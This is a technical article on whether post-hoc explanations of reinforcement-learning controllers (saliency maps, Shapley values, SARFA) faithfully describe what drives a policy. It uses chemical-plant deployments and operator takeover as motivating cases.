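# Unfaithful post-hoc explanations of reinforcement-learning policies

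## Learned controllers, post-hoc explanations and takeover

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions by trial and error, using a numerical reward that follows each action. It became famous through games, and since 2022 a program trained this way has controlled valves in at least one chemical plant. A trained controller outputs actions without giving reasons, so people use a separate method to explain its behaviour after training. The result, which might be a heat map over an image or a ranking of sensors, is called a post-hoc explanation. Its faithfulness is the degree to which its claims about what drives the controller are true. An unfaithful explanation can look sensible even to an expert, and it can do harm if an operator has to take over the plant and acts on it.

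### How a reinforcement-learning controller works

A controller might run a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the column from below, and the controller sets the steam valve. At each step, perhaps once a minute, the controller receives the *state*, a list of numbers such as temperatures, pressures, a liquid level and the composition of the product. This list is more precisely called an *observation* when, as here, instruments measure only part of what happens inside the column. The controller responds with an *action*, here a change in the valve's opening. The column then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a *reward*, a single number calculated from a formula the engineers wrote beforehand. The formula might subtract points for impure product and for every tonne of steam used.

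A valve move that looks good now can spoil the product an hour later, so training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the discounted sum of all future rewards, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps further off counts for a little over a third of its face value.

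The *policy* is the learned rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The *Q-value* of an action is the estimated return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the average action in the same state. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give it as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected return from following the policy from state $s$. Suppose the column is running cold, and the policy opens the valve three times in four. If opening the valve has a Q-value of 10 and leaving it alone has a Q-value of 6, then $V(s)$ is 9, so opening it has an advantage of +1 and leaving it alone has an advantage of −3.

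Deep reinforcement learning represents these functions with a neural network. A deep Q-network (DQN) maps the state to a Q-value for every action, and the controller takes the action with the highest Q-value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network that outputs action probabilities directly. It uses advantage estimates to make good actions more probable, and it limits how much each update can change the policy.

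### Plants that run on learned controllers

ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a column there where operators had to adjust two valves by hand, because the plant's distributed control system (the computers that run its ordinary control loops) could not hold the liquid level steady and save steam at the same time. They adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, an automation company, trained its reinforcement-learning algorithm on a simulator of the column. For six months, operators reviewed the algorithm's proposed settings and typed in the ones they accepted. The algorithm then ran the valves alone for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without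 a manual takeover.

Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had officially adopted the algorithm after a further field test of almost a year. Control Global reports more than four years of routine service and a steam saving of about 40% compared with manual control. These figures come from the vendor and a satisfied customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers jointly run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reported that, in initial results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the absorbing chemical), and operators intervened manually much less. A detailed evaluation was still under way. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), the company has since made AI control a standard part of its main plant-control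 product, on sale from 19 November 2026.

Both plants use an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). The name suggests a kernel method, which computes its output from how similar the current state is to stored states, and Yokogawa does not describe it as a neural network. Most research on explaining learned policies studies neural networks that play Atari games, so its results apply to these plants only where they do not depend on the network's internals.

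### Why the policy gives no reasons

Conventional controllers are open to inspection. The most common kind, the PID controller, adds three terms (the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change), and an engineer who knows the three coefficients can say why the valve moved. A neural policy is also arithmetic, but there is too much of it to follow in this way. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) is fairly small, yet its listed layer sizes imply more than a million weights in one layer, and no single weight stands for a reason such as "the tray is cold". A plant controller with a dozen sensors could use a much smaller network, but a few thousand weights would be no easier to read as reasons.

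Watching the controller at work does not settle the matter either, as an invented example shows. A steam-valve controller reads two numbers. $T$ is the deviation of a tray temperature from its target, and $C$ is the deviation in the reading of an analyser, an instrument that measures the product's composition. Both use the same scale, and both count as positive when the column needs more steam. In training, $T$ and $C$ were always equal. The rule that the controller learned is

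$$\text{valve change} = 4 \times C$$

and $T$ plays no part in it. But the rules $4 \times T$ and $2T + 2C$ would have moved the valve by exactly the same amount at every moment of training and earned exactly the same rewards. Nobody could tell the three apart from the training record, however long. They differ only once $T$ and $C$ differ, for instance because the analyser has started to drift.

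Exact equality is a simplification, but temperature and composition do move together in a real column, which is why operators often control a tray temperature as a stand-in for composition.

### How post-hoc explanations are made

One way to avoid the problem is to train a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree or a short set of rules. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls such explanations intrinsic and counts 54 works on such policies. Post-hoc methods instead explain an opaque policy without changing it. Many produce an *attribution*, which scores each input by importance. An attribution over an image, with one score per pixel or region, is called a *saliency map*.

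The attribution that takes the least computation is a gradient. For an output $f$ (say, the valve change) and an input $x_i$, the score is the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes when that input moves slightly and every other input stays fixed. The routine that trains the network already computes derivatives, so the scores take almost no extra work to produce. Greydanus and colleagues grant that a gradient has a clear mathematical meaning, but they object that the small change to a game frame that most affects the output tends to produce a frame no game would show, and that the resulting maps are hard to read. Readability is less of a problem with twelve sensors than with thousands of pixels. The larger problem on a plant is units, because a score per degree and a score per bar can't be compared until someone chooses a common scale.

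Perturbation methods spoil part of the input and record how much the output changes. Covering a patch of the picture with a grey square is the obvious way, but a square has edges and a colour of its own, and Greydanus and colleagues remark that it might make an image classifier more confident that it has an elephant in front of it. They blur instead. With $I$ the frame, $A$ a blurred copy and $M$ a soft mask centred on the chosen spot, the altered frame is

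$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the spot's score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ stands for the network's raw action scores, before it turns them into probabilities. They repeated this for one spot in every five pixels along each side of an 80 × 80 frame, which comes to 256 altered copies of each frame. On the game Pong, with the ball on its way to the program's paddle, the map lit up around the paddle and hardly at all around the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the policy was exploiting a fully predictable opponent. That may well be right, but it is a story about the policy that goes some way beyond the scores. A sensor reading has no neighbourhood to blur, so on a plant somebody has to decide what to put in its place.

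Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Let $F$ be the set of all players and $v(C)$ what a group $C$ achieves without the others. (This $C$ is a set, and has nothing to do with the analyser.) The share of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

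The bracket is what player $i$ adds by joining the group $C$, and the fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of $C$ arrive before $i$. So the formula averages a player's contribution over every order of arrival. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Any two parties make a majority, so the party that arrives second always completes one. Each party arrives second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets one third, including the one with only 2 seats.

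Shapley values explain a policy's output by giving each sensor reading a score. They treat the readings as players in a game, where $v(C)$ is the policy's output when only the readings in $C$ are available. The scores add up to the difference between the output with all readings and the output with none, and a reading that never changes $v$ gets zero. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only way of assigning scores that meets these conditions and two more, on symmetry and on adding games. Twenty sensors have more than a million subsets, so in practice software has to sample them. A policy also needs a number at every input, so $v(C)$ is undefined until someone chooses how to fill in the missing readings. Beechey and colleagues describe two common choices: values that are likely given the known readings, or values drawn without regard to them. Shapley's guarantee applies to whichever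 $v$ results from that choice.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, rather than giving scores. For example, if the analyser had read one unit lower, the controller would not have moved the valve. To find such an explanation, a program searches for an altered state, as close as possible to the real one, in which the policy chooses a different action. Someone must first define "close" and, for a valve that moves continuously, decide how large a difference counts as a different action. Saulières, citing an earlier survey, notes that counterfactual explanations are under-represented in work on reinforcement learning. Their form suits a control room because operators already think about what would have happened otherwise. But the column may be physically unable to reach the nearest altered state.

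### Takeover

In a takeover, control passes from the automatic controller to a human operator. It may be planned, as when engineers want to replace the model, or forced, as when an instrument fails or the operator no longer trusts what the valve is doing. Beechey and colleagues ask whether an operator should entrust a nuclear fusion reactor to a controller whose decisions the operator cannot understand. In a takeover the operator gets control back, with the system in a state that the operator did not bring about and perhaps with little time to study it.

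Long before anyone trained a plant controller by reinforcement learning, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The operator still has to monitor the system, and to take over or call for help when it goes wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that taking over requires manual control skills and diagnosing the fault requires cognitive ones. Human Factors 101's restatement of her argument, *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), notes that manual skills fade without use and that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time. The operator therefore has to take over with little recent practice, when the process is hardest to handle.

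Her subject was process control, so her argument applies almost directly to Yokkaichi. The staff there say that if things go wrong they can stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation. For these two valves, which the DCS could never control automatically, that presumably means operating them by hand. Operators once did so about every 15 minutes, or nearly a hundred times a day, but anyone who joined after 2022 may hardly have done it at all. Experienced operators have a further problem. The learned controller sometimes makes valve moves that staff told Yokogawa "humans would never think of", so years of manual practice are a poor guide to what it was doing when they took over.

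An operator might turn to an explanation at this point. Suppose the analyser and the tray temperature in the invented column begin to disagree while the valve keeps opening. The operator needs to know which of the two readings the controller is acting on, and an on-screen ranking of sensors would offer an answer within seconds. Neither Yokogawa nor Control Global mentions such a display at Yokkaichi. During the 35-day run, operators there who were uneasy about the valves phoned a colleague and asked whether it was all right to stop the AI.

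## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They write about language processing, but the definition also applies to policies. In the invented column, an on-screen ranking of sensors would help the operator only if it were faithful to the policy. The valve follows the rule $4 \times C$, so a ranking with the analyser on top would be faithful. A ranking with the tray temperature on top would be unfaithful, though many engineers would find it just as sensible.

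The term "reasoning process" is hard to define, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves ask what a model's reasoning process is and how two of them could be compared. It is easier to ask what the policy would do if the explanation were true. If the policy moves the valve in response to the analyser reading $C$ and not the tray temperature $T$, then lowering $C$ alone must change the valve's move, and lowering $T$ alone must not. Anyone with a copy of the policy can check this by feeding it both altered inputs. An explanation is faithful to the degree that the policy responds as the explanation implies.

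### One list of scores, several claims

This check requires a definite claim, which an attribution seldom provides. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that people can read the same list of scores as a prediction of how much the output will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of the few inputs that matter.

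Explanation infidelity, a measure they take from earlier work by Yeh and colleagues, treats the scores as a prediction:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ the output, $\phi$ the list of scores and $I$ a change to the inputs, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. The term $\phi^\top I$ is the change in output predicted from the scores, and the square bracket is the actual change. A result of zero means every prediction was right.

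For the invented column, the true attribution is 4 for $C$ and 0 for $T$, and a false one is 2 for each. If a tester lowers $T$ alone by one unit, the valve command doesn't change. The true attribution predicts this, but the false one predicts a change of 2, for a squared error of 4. If the tester lowers $C$ alone by one unit, the command changes by 4, and the false attribution is again off by 2. But if the tester lowers both readings together, as always happened in training, both attributions correctly predict a change of 4 and have zero error. A tester who tries only the changes that the column normally produces therefore can't detect the false attribution.

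Two other measures use the scores to select the top-scoring inputs. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the output when only the selected inputs remain, and a small drop suggests that the explanation is faithful. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when the selected inputs are removed, and a large drop suggests the same. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four inputs and an output of 20, which falls by 12, 3, 2 or 1 depending on which input is removed. They then compared three attributions, selecting the two top-scoring inputs from each.

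| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Selection | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of changing any single input but comes last on the other two measures. This can happen because the inputs interact, so the effect of removing two together is not the sum of their separate effects. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement, accuracy about the model's behaviour, but that this requirement is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims and which comparisons are relevant to that claim.

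The operator with two disagreeing instruments wants to know what the valve would do if one reading were different, so the natural measure is infidelity, computed by changing one reading at a time. Comprehensiveness suits a classifier, where a falling score always means weaker support for the answer. It fits the operator's case less well because a valve can move either way, and someone would have to decide which movements count in the explanation's favour.

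### The assumptions behind the usual tests

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the faithfulness tests then in use, without necessarily endorsing the assumptions. The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. An explanation that is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, is also unfaithful wherever its decisions differ from the original model's.

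The *prediction assumption* applies the same idea to a single model. It holds that the model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method that gives very different explanations for two nearly identical cases would then be unfaithful. The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heat maps rely on this assumption, as does the common test of erasing the top-scoring inputs to see whether the decision changes.

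None of these assumptions holds in general. The linearity assumption fails when inputs interact, as in the four-input model. The prediction assumption fails for a policy that shuts a valve when either the pressure or the level passes its limit. In one state the pressure is just over its limit and the level is just under, and in another the reverse is true. The readings are almost the same and the policy shuts the valve in both states, but the reason is the pressure in the first and the level in the second.

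Jacovi and Goldberg mainly object to how researchers use such tests. A single counterexample disproves faithfulness, but proving it would require checking a vast number of inputs, perhaps all of them. An explanation is also an approximation that loses information, so it will deviate from the model somewhere. Researchers can therefore keep showing that one method after another is "not faithful", which Jacovi and Goldberg call unproductive. They want researchers to assess degrees of faithfulness instead, either for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space, but they leave open how to measure them.

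The argument from approximation is strongest against an explanation of the whole policy. A narrow claim about one moment, such as "one unit less on the analyser would have changed the valve's move by 4", can be true without approximation. Still, it makes sense to grade faithfulness separately for each operating region of a plant. An attribution method might be accurate in steady running and worthless during start-up, and a forced takeover is likely to come in conditions that were rare in training. A score averaged over a year of operation would hide how the method performed in those conditions.

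### Plausibility, stability, usefulness and agreement

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no sign that it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need one. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2022) raises the same concern about game-playing policies, warning that user studies alone might measure only how convincing a saliency map looks.

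An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones by the patient information in the background of the image. A heat map that highlights this background would look absurd to a radiologist but would correctly show what the classifier relies on. Lago and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, propose checking plausibility before faithfulness and testing only methods that pass both in trials with clinicians. Checking plausibility first risks rejecting a heat map that reveals such a flaw in the classifier.

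Stability, which Lago and colleagues call consistency, means that small changes to the input barely change the explanation. In their example with synthetic mammograms, the heat maps shifted noticeably with the X-ray dose and with rotation while the detector's accuracy held steady. That is a reason to suspect the heat maps, although a detector can keep its accuracy while using different pixels. An explanation can also easily be stable without being faithful. For example, a display that always put the tray temperature first would be perfectly stable, regardless of which inputs the policy used.

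An explanation can also help people while being false. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a program answers questions about a text and highlights words in it as its reasons. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words, and they do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresents what the program used. The highlights help only by signaling whether the answer is correct, which a green or red light could do without giving false reasons.

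Agreement between two explanation methods is perhaps the easiest of these properties to mistake for faithfulness, because the numbers can be impressive. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) studied high-pressure grinding rolls, which crush ore between two rotating cylinders. An optimiser recommends a pressure and a roll speed based on the production targets and the feed. When the recommendation changes, Darm and colleagues divide the change among 22 inputs. KernelSHAP, the usual sampling method for estimating Shapley values, solves the optimisation repeatedly and took about 363 seconds with 1,000 samples. Their faster method, GradientSHAP, adds up derivatives along a straight line from the old operating point to the new one and took about 8 seconds. Over 72 pairs of operating points,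 the two methods' scores correlated above 0.99 for every single-number input except the product target.

The fast method is a good substitute for KernelSHAP on this machine. Their agreement doesn't show that either is faithful, because two methods that share a mistake can also agree. The fast method needed only two or three points along the line, which suggests that the optimiser's response was close to linear between the operating points. Many attribution methods give the same result on a linear function, but a policy network may be far from linear.

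There is still some reason for optimism about the grinding rolls. The derivatives come from the actual optimiser, and Darm and colleagues claim only a "principled foundation for faithful explanations". The explanations would also be simple to check directly. In their published example, the recommended pressure falls from 125 to 122 bar, and the explanation attributes a fall of about 3.5 bar to a coarser product target and a rise of about 0.5 bar to coarser feed. Someone could restore the old product target, solve again and see whether the pressure rises by about 3.5 bar, but Darm and colleagues report no such check. Three domain experts found the explanations, which a language model had put into words, helpful and accurate, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. One reviewer could not interpret the raw scores, and the final version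 omits them.

### Behaviour and mechanism

An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it correctly describes how outputs depend on inputs, and *mechanistic faithfulness* if it correctly describes the computation that connects them. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, draw this distinction for driving programs that write out their reasoning before they steer. To establish mechanistic faithfulness, a tester has to intervene on the intermediate steps. If the tester replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right. Behavioural faithfulness, as they use the term, requires only that the recorded reasoning and actions be consistent. They regard this consistency as necessary but not sufficient, because a program could write reasoning that fits its action but compute the action in another way.

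In reinforcement learning, "fidelity" often has an even narrower meaning. *ReShap* (2026) explains a policy through a simpler one that people can read, and defines the fidelity score as the share of states in which both choose the same action. The score depends heavily on which states are used. On the training record of the invented column, the rule $2T + 2C$ would score 100% as a stand-in for the policy, even though it is wrong about the tray temperature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that when a substitute model's outputs match the original's, the match supports only those conclusions about the original that behaviour can distinguish. Testing the policy on states in which $T$ and $C$ differ would show that the rule is wrong, without a look inside the network.

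Operators mostly ask behavioural questions, such as which reading is moving the valve, and these concern the controller's inputs and outputs. This is convenient for plants such as Yokkaichi, because one can test a behavioural claim on any controller that accepts test inputs, whether or not it is a neural network. Mechanistic claims matter more to the engineers who modify the controller.

### Where a false belief comes from

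If the operator of the hypothetical column forms a false belief after reading a display of attributions, the error can have three sources.

An explanation method may compute its scores inaccurately. In the grinding-roll work, KernelSHAP's ten-sample estimates varied widely around its 1,000-sample result. A display that used ten samples to save time could rank the tray temperature first by chance, and that claim would be false however it was interpreted.

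The method may also measure something other than what the operator asked about. Suppose both deviations average zero, and at some moment $T = C = 1$ and the valve command changes by 4. A Shapley method that fills in a missing reading with its likely value will infer $C = 1$ from $T = 1$, because the two were always equal in training. Either reading alone then yields the full 4 and adding the other changes nothing, so each gets a score of 2. The arithmetic is correct, but these scores measure how much each reading reveals about what the valve will do, and the operator wanted to know which reading moves it. Filling in missing readings without regard to the known ones gives 4 to $C$ and 0 to $T$.

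Finally, a reader may infer too much from an accurate explanation. The display correctly puts the analyser first, but the operator mistakes this description of the policy for a description of the column. The operator concludes that the product is off specification and that the column needs more steam, when in fact the analyser has drifted. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) raises a similar problem for science, where an explanation can accurately report what a model relies on even though the model and the phenomenon work differently inside.

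More samples or a corrected program will fix an explanation that was computed wrongly, but one that answers the wrong question needs a different method, or at least a caption that accurately describes what it shows. More accurate scores would not help the operator who trusts a drifting analyser, but a line on the screen such as "shows what the controller uses, not whether the reading is correct" might.

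It is hard to tell from outside whether an explanation is wrong or has been misinterpreted. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* notes that when people form a wrong hypothesis from a saliency map, either the map was faulty or they misread it. A vendor can also exploit this ambiguity. If its scores fail as predictions, it can reply that they were never meant as predictions, and so pass off a wrong computation as the answer to a different question. Writing down what the scores are supposed to show before testing them prevents this.

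### Hard cases

Two networks can give identical outputs but compute them differently. For example, one might compute $4C$ and the other $2(C + T) + 2(C - T)$, which always equals $4C$. The claim that the tray temperature, $T$, has no effect on the valve is true of both networks, but the claim that the network does not use the tray temperature is true only of the first, because the second uses $T$ and then cancels it out. A method that makes behavioural claims should therefore give both networks the same explanation, as the model assumption requires, while a method that makes mechanistic claims should give them different ones. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines faithfulness mechanistically, as the extent to which the intermediate values an explanation predicts at each layer match the network's own. Under this definition,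 matching outputs are not enough if the algorithms differ.

More often, two models agree only on the data at hand. *Position* (2026), a paper about models in science, gives an example from genetics. Mendel's mechanism of inheritance produces four types of offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1, and so does an invented mechanism that assigns each of two traits independently with a probability of three quarters. Counts from that generation cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, but the invented one cannot account for several designed crosses together. Similarly, the rules $4C$ and $4T$ cannot be distinguished until the analyser drifts, and an explanation that fits both rules equally well has not yet explained the policy.

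An attribution can highlight the right input even when the policy uses that input in a way nobody would guess. Suppose a policy receives the last few readings from a composition analyser, which holds its last value during calibration. In training, calibrations always came just before a change of feed, so the policy learned to open the valve whenever the reading stopped moving. An operator who sees a display that correctly names the analyser may then wrongly infer that the valve responds to composition.

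Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a Trojan explanation. They studied text classifiers that first highlight some words and then decide from those words alone, so the highlights are faithful by construction. They trained a separate network to predict the classifier's decision from the pattern of the highlighting, without the words. For one such classifier, its predictions were right 59.7% of the time on a task with two answers and 41.4% of the time on one with four. They concede that this does not prove the classifier used the pattern, but nothing in the design rules it out. They conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is "vague and incomplete" without an account of what people will take the explanation to mean.

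A saliency map can also be correct by chance. A method that highlights any bright moving object will highlight the ball in a video game whether or not the policy uses it. If the policy does use the ball, that part of the map is correct. One correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that the method is reliable, and the method also needs to be tested on policies that don't use the ball.

The last case is a list of causes that is true but incomplete. Shanklin and colleagues give an example from lending, where US creditors must state the principal reasons for refusing a loan. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments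 and inquiries. Both did raise the score, but correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would have lowered it by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. The list is faithful if it is meant to show the two largest Shapley values, but not if it is meant to show which two corrections would help most.

Testing one input at a time can miss the true causes of an action. Suppose a policy shuts a valve when either the pressure or the level is out of range, and both are. Correcting either reading alone leaves the valve shut, so each test shows no effect, and an operator who trusted these results would wrongly rule out both causes.

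## Explaining an action, a value estimate or an outcome

An operator who asks why the controller opened the steam valve may want to know why it opened the valve instead of leaving it alone, why it estimates a low return for the next hour, or what good the open valve will do. A ranking of sensors that faithfully answers one of these questions can be a false answer to the others. Beechey and colleagues name the three things being explained. *Behaviour* is the policy's choice of action in a given state, a *prediction* is an estimate of the return made by the controller or by someone watching it, and an *outcome* is what the actions lead to, which they measure as the expected return.

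Predictions and outcomes are easy to confuse because both concern the return. Explaining a prediction means finding how informative a reading is about future return, whereas explaining an outcome means finding how much return the policy would lose if it had to act without that reading.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a driverless car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the one at the second points left and shows 2. The car loses one point for each turn and gains ten for arriving, so its expected score is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also lead to the destination by an equally long route, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. Direction and distance get equal Shapley values here because either one is enough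 to identify the junction.

| What the scores explain | Each reading's score, first junction | Each reading's score, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the car turns according to the sign, so the sign gets a positive score for the behaviour. Its score for the outcome is zero, since both turns are equally good. Its score for the value estimate is negative, because it shows that the car still has a long way to go, which lowers the estimate from an average of 8.5 to 8. All three scores are correct for the same reading of the sign.

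### Half the squared change

Greydanus and colleagues used game-playing networks with one output for each action and another for the value estimate. They drew one saliency map for the actions and another for the value estimate. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, a trained program's action map focused on the ball and paddle. Its value map highlighted the far left of the wall, where the program was about to dig a tunnel, and continued to highlight it for the next 70 frames.

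A deep Q-network has no separate outputs. Each Q-value combines how good the state is, which is common to all actions, with how good the particular action is. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* nevertheless applies the formula of Greydanus and colleagues to such networks, with Q-values in place of the action scores:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl(Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)\bigr)^2$$

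Here $s$ is the original frame, $s'$ is the frame with one region blurred, and the sum runs over all actions.

Take a program with two actions whose Q-values are 50 and 51, so that it chooses the second. Someone blurs a corner of the frame, and the Q-values fall to 10 and 11. The score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(50-10)^2 + (51-11)^2\bigr] = 1600$$

But the program still chooses the second action after the corner is blurred. That action's advantage over the plain average of the Q-values is 51 − 50.5 = 0.5 before the blur and 11 − 10.5 = 0.5 after it. Blurring the centre of the frame instead leaves the first Q-value at 50 and lowers the second to 49, so the program switches to the first action. The score for the centre is only 2. The corner's score is 800 times as high, although only blurring the centre changes the program's choice.

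The corner's score of 1600 is a fair account of the value estimate but an unfaithful explanation of the action. An earlier formula by Iyer and colleagues, which looks only at the chosen action's Q-value, has the same problem, because that Q-value falls by 40 when the corner is removed and by only 2 when the centre is removed. The original version of the formula, which uses action scores, could in principle fail in the same way. Converting the scores to probabilities would cancel any amount added to all of them, but Greydanus and colleagues kept the raw scores because they gave sharper maps. The formula's maps also turned out to depend little on the weights of the network's output layer, which matter most for the choice of action.

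### Scoring the choice alone

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, used a chess position to criticize both formulas. White moves a bishop to b6, where a knight protects it, and traps a black rook and the black queen. White's queen plays no part in this, but both formulas highlight it because removing it from the board lowers the value of every white move.

Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), starts by converting the Q-values into shares that add up to 1. With $\hat a$ as the chosen action, it measures how much that action's share falls:

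$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

A change common to all Q-values cancels out of $P$. SARFA then leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, and compares these before and after the perturbation. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when the shares have not changed. The final score is

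$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

This is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, and it is low whenever either of them is low.

In the two-action example, blurring the corner leaves the chosen action's share at 0.73, so $\Delta p$ and the score are both zero. Blurring the centre lowers the share to 0.27. With only one other action, $K$ stays at 1.

| Blurred area | Q-values afterwards | Half the squared change | Fall in the chosen Q-value | SARFA |
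|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 10 and 11 | 1600 | 40 | 0 |
| Centre | 50 and 49 | 2 | 2 | 0.63 |

I find no fault with $\Delta p$ here, but $K$ is more debatable.

Puri and colleagues want a low score for a black pawn whose removal would improve a different white move, bishop to b4, without affecting the move to b6. But the pawn may be the reason White preferred b6 to b4. Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 51 and two others have 50 each, and a perturbation raises one of the others to 53. The program would then switch to that action, and $\Delta p$ is again 0.46, but $K$ falls to 0.67 and the score to 0.55. The penalty is modest here, but it applies to a feature that correctly explains why the program chose one action over another.

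SARFA's scores also depend on the units of the reward. If the engineers had divided every reward by ten, the Q-values would be 5.0 and 5.1 and the policy would act as before, but the centre's score would drop from 0.63 to about 0.10. The method needs a Q-value for each of a set of discrete actions, so it can't be applied to a valve that moves continuously unless someone divides the valve's travel into steps.

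To evaluate their method, SARFA, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the marks best, but this agreement measures only whether the maps are plausible to people, without testing whether they are faithful to what determined the policy's move.

### The score display in Pac-Man

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* compares SARFA with four other perturbation methods on deep Q-networks for four games. On Pac-Man, the other methods frequently highlighted the on-screen score, but SARFA did not in any map the researchers looked at.

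A player doesn't need to know the score to choose a move in Pac-Man. The score is still a good indicator of the state's value, even though the return excludes points already won, presumably because it shows how far the game has progressed. A method that measures changes in Q-values should therefore highlight the score display, while a method that measures the preference for one action should not. This disagreement does not show that either method is faulty.

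The benchmark also tested each map separately against the chosen action's Q-value and its advantage. When the test hid pixels by blacking them out, a simple method that covers patches of the frame generally did best on Q-values, and SARFA generally did best on advantages. Breakout was an exception, and the results changed a good deal when the test hid pixels in other ways.

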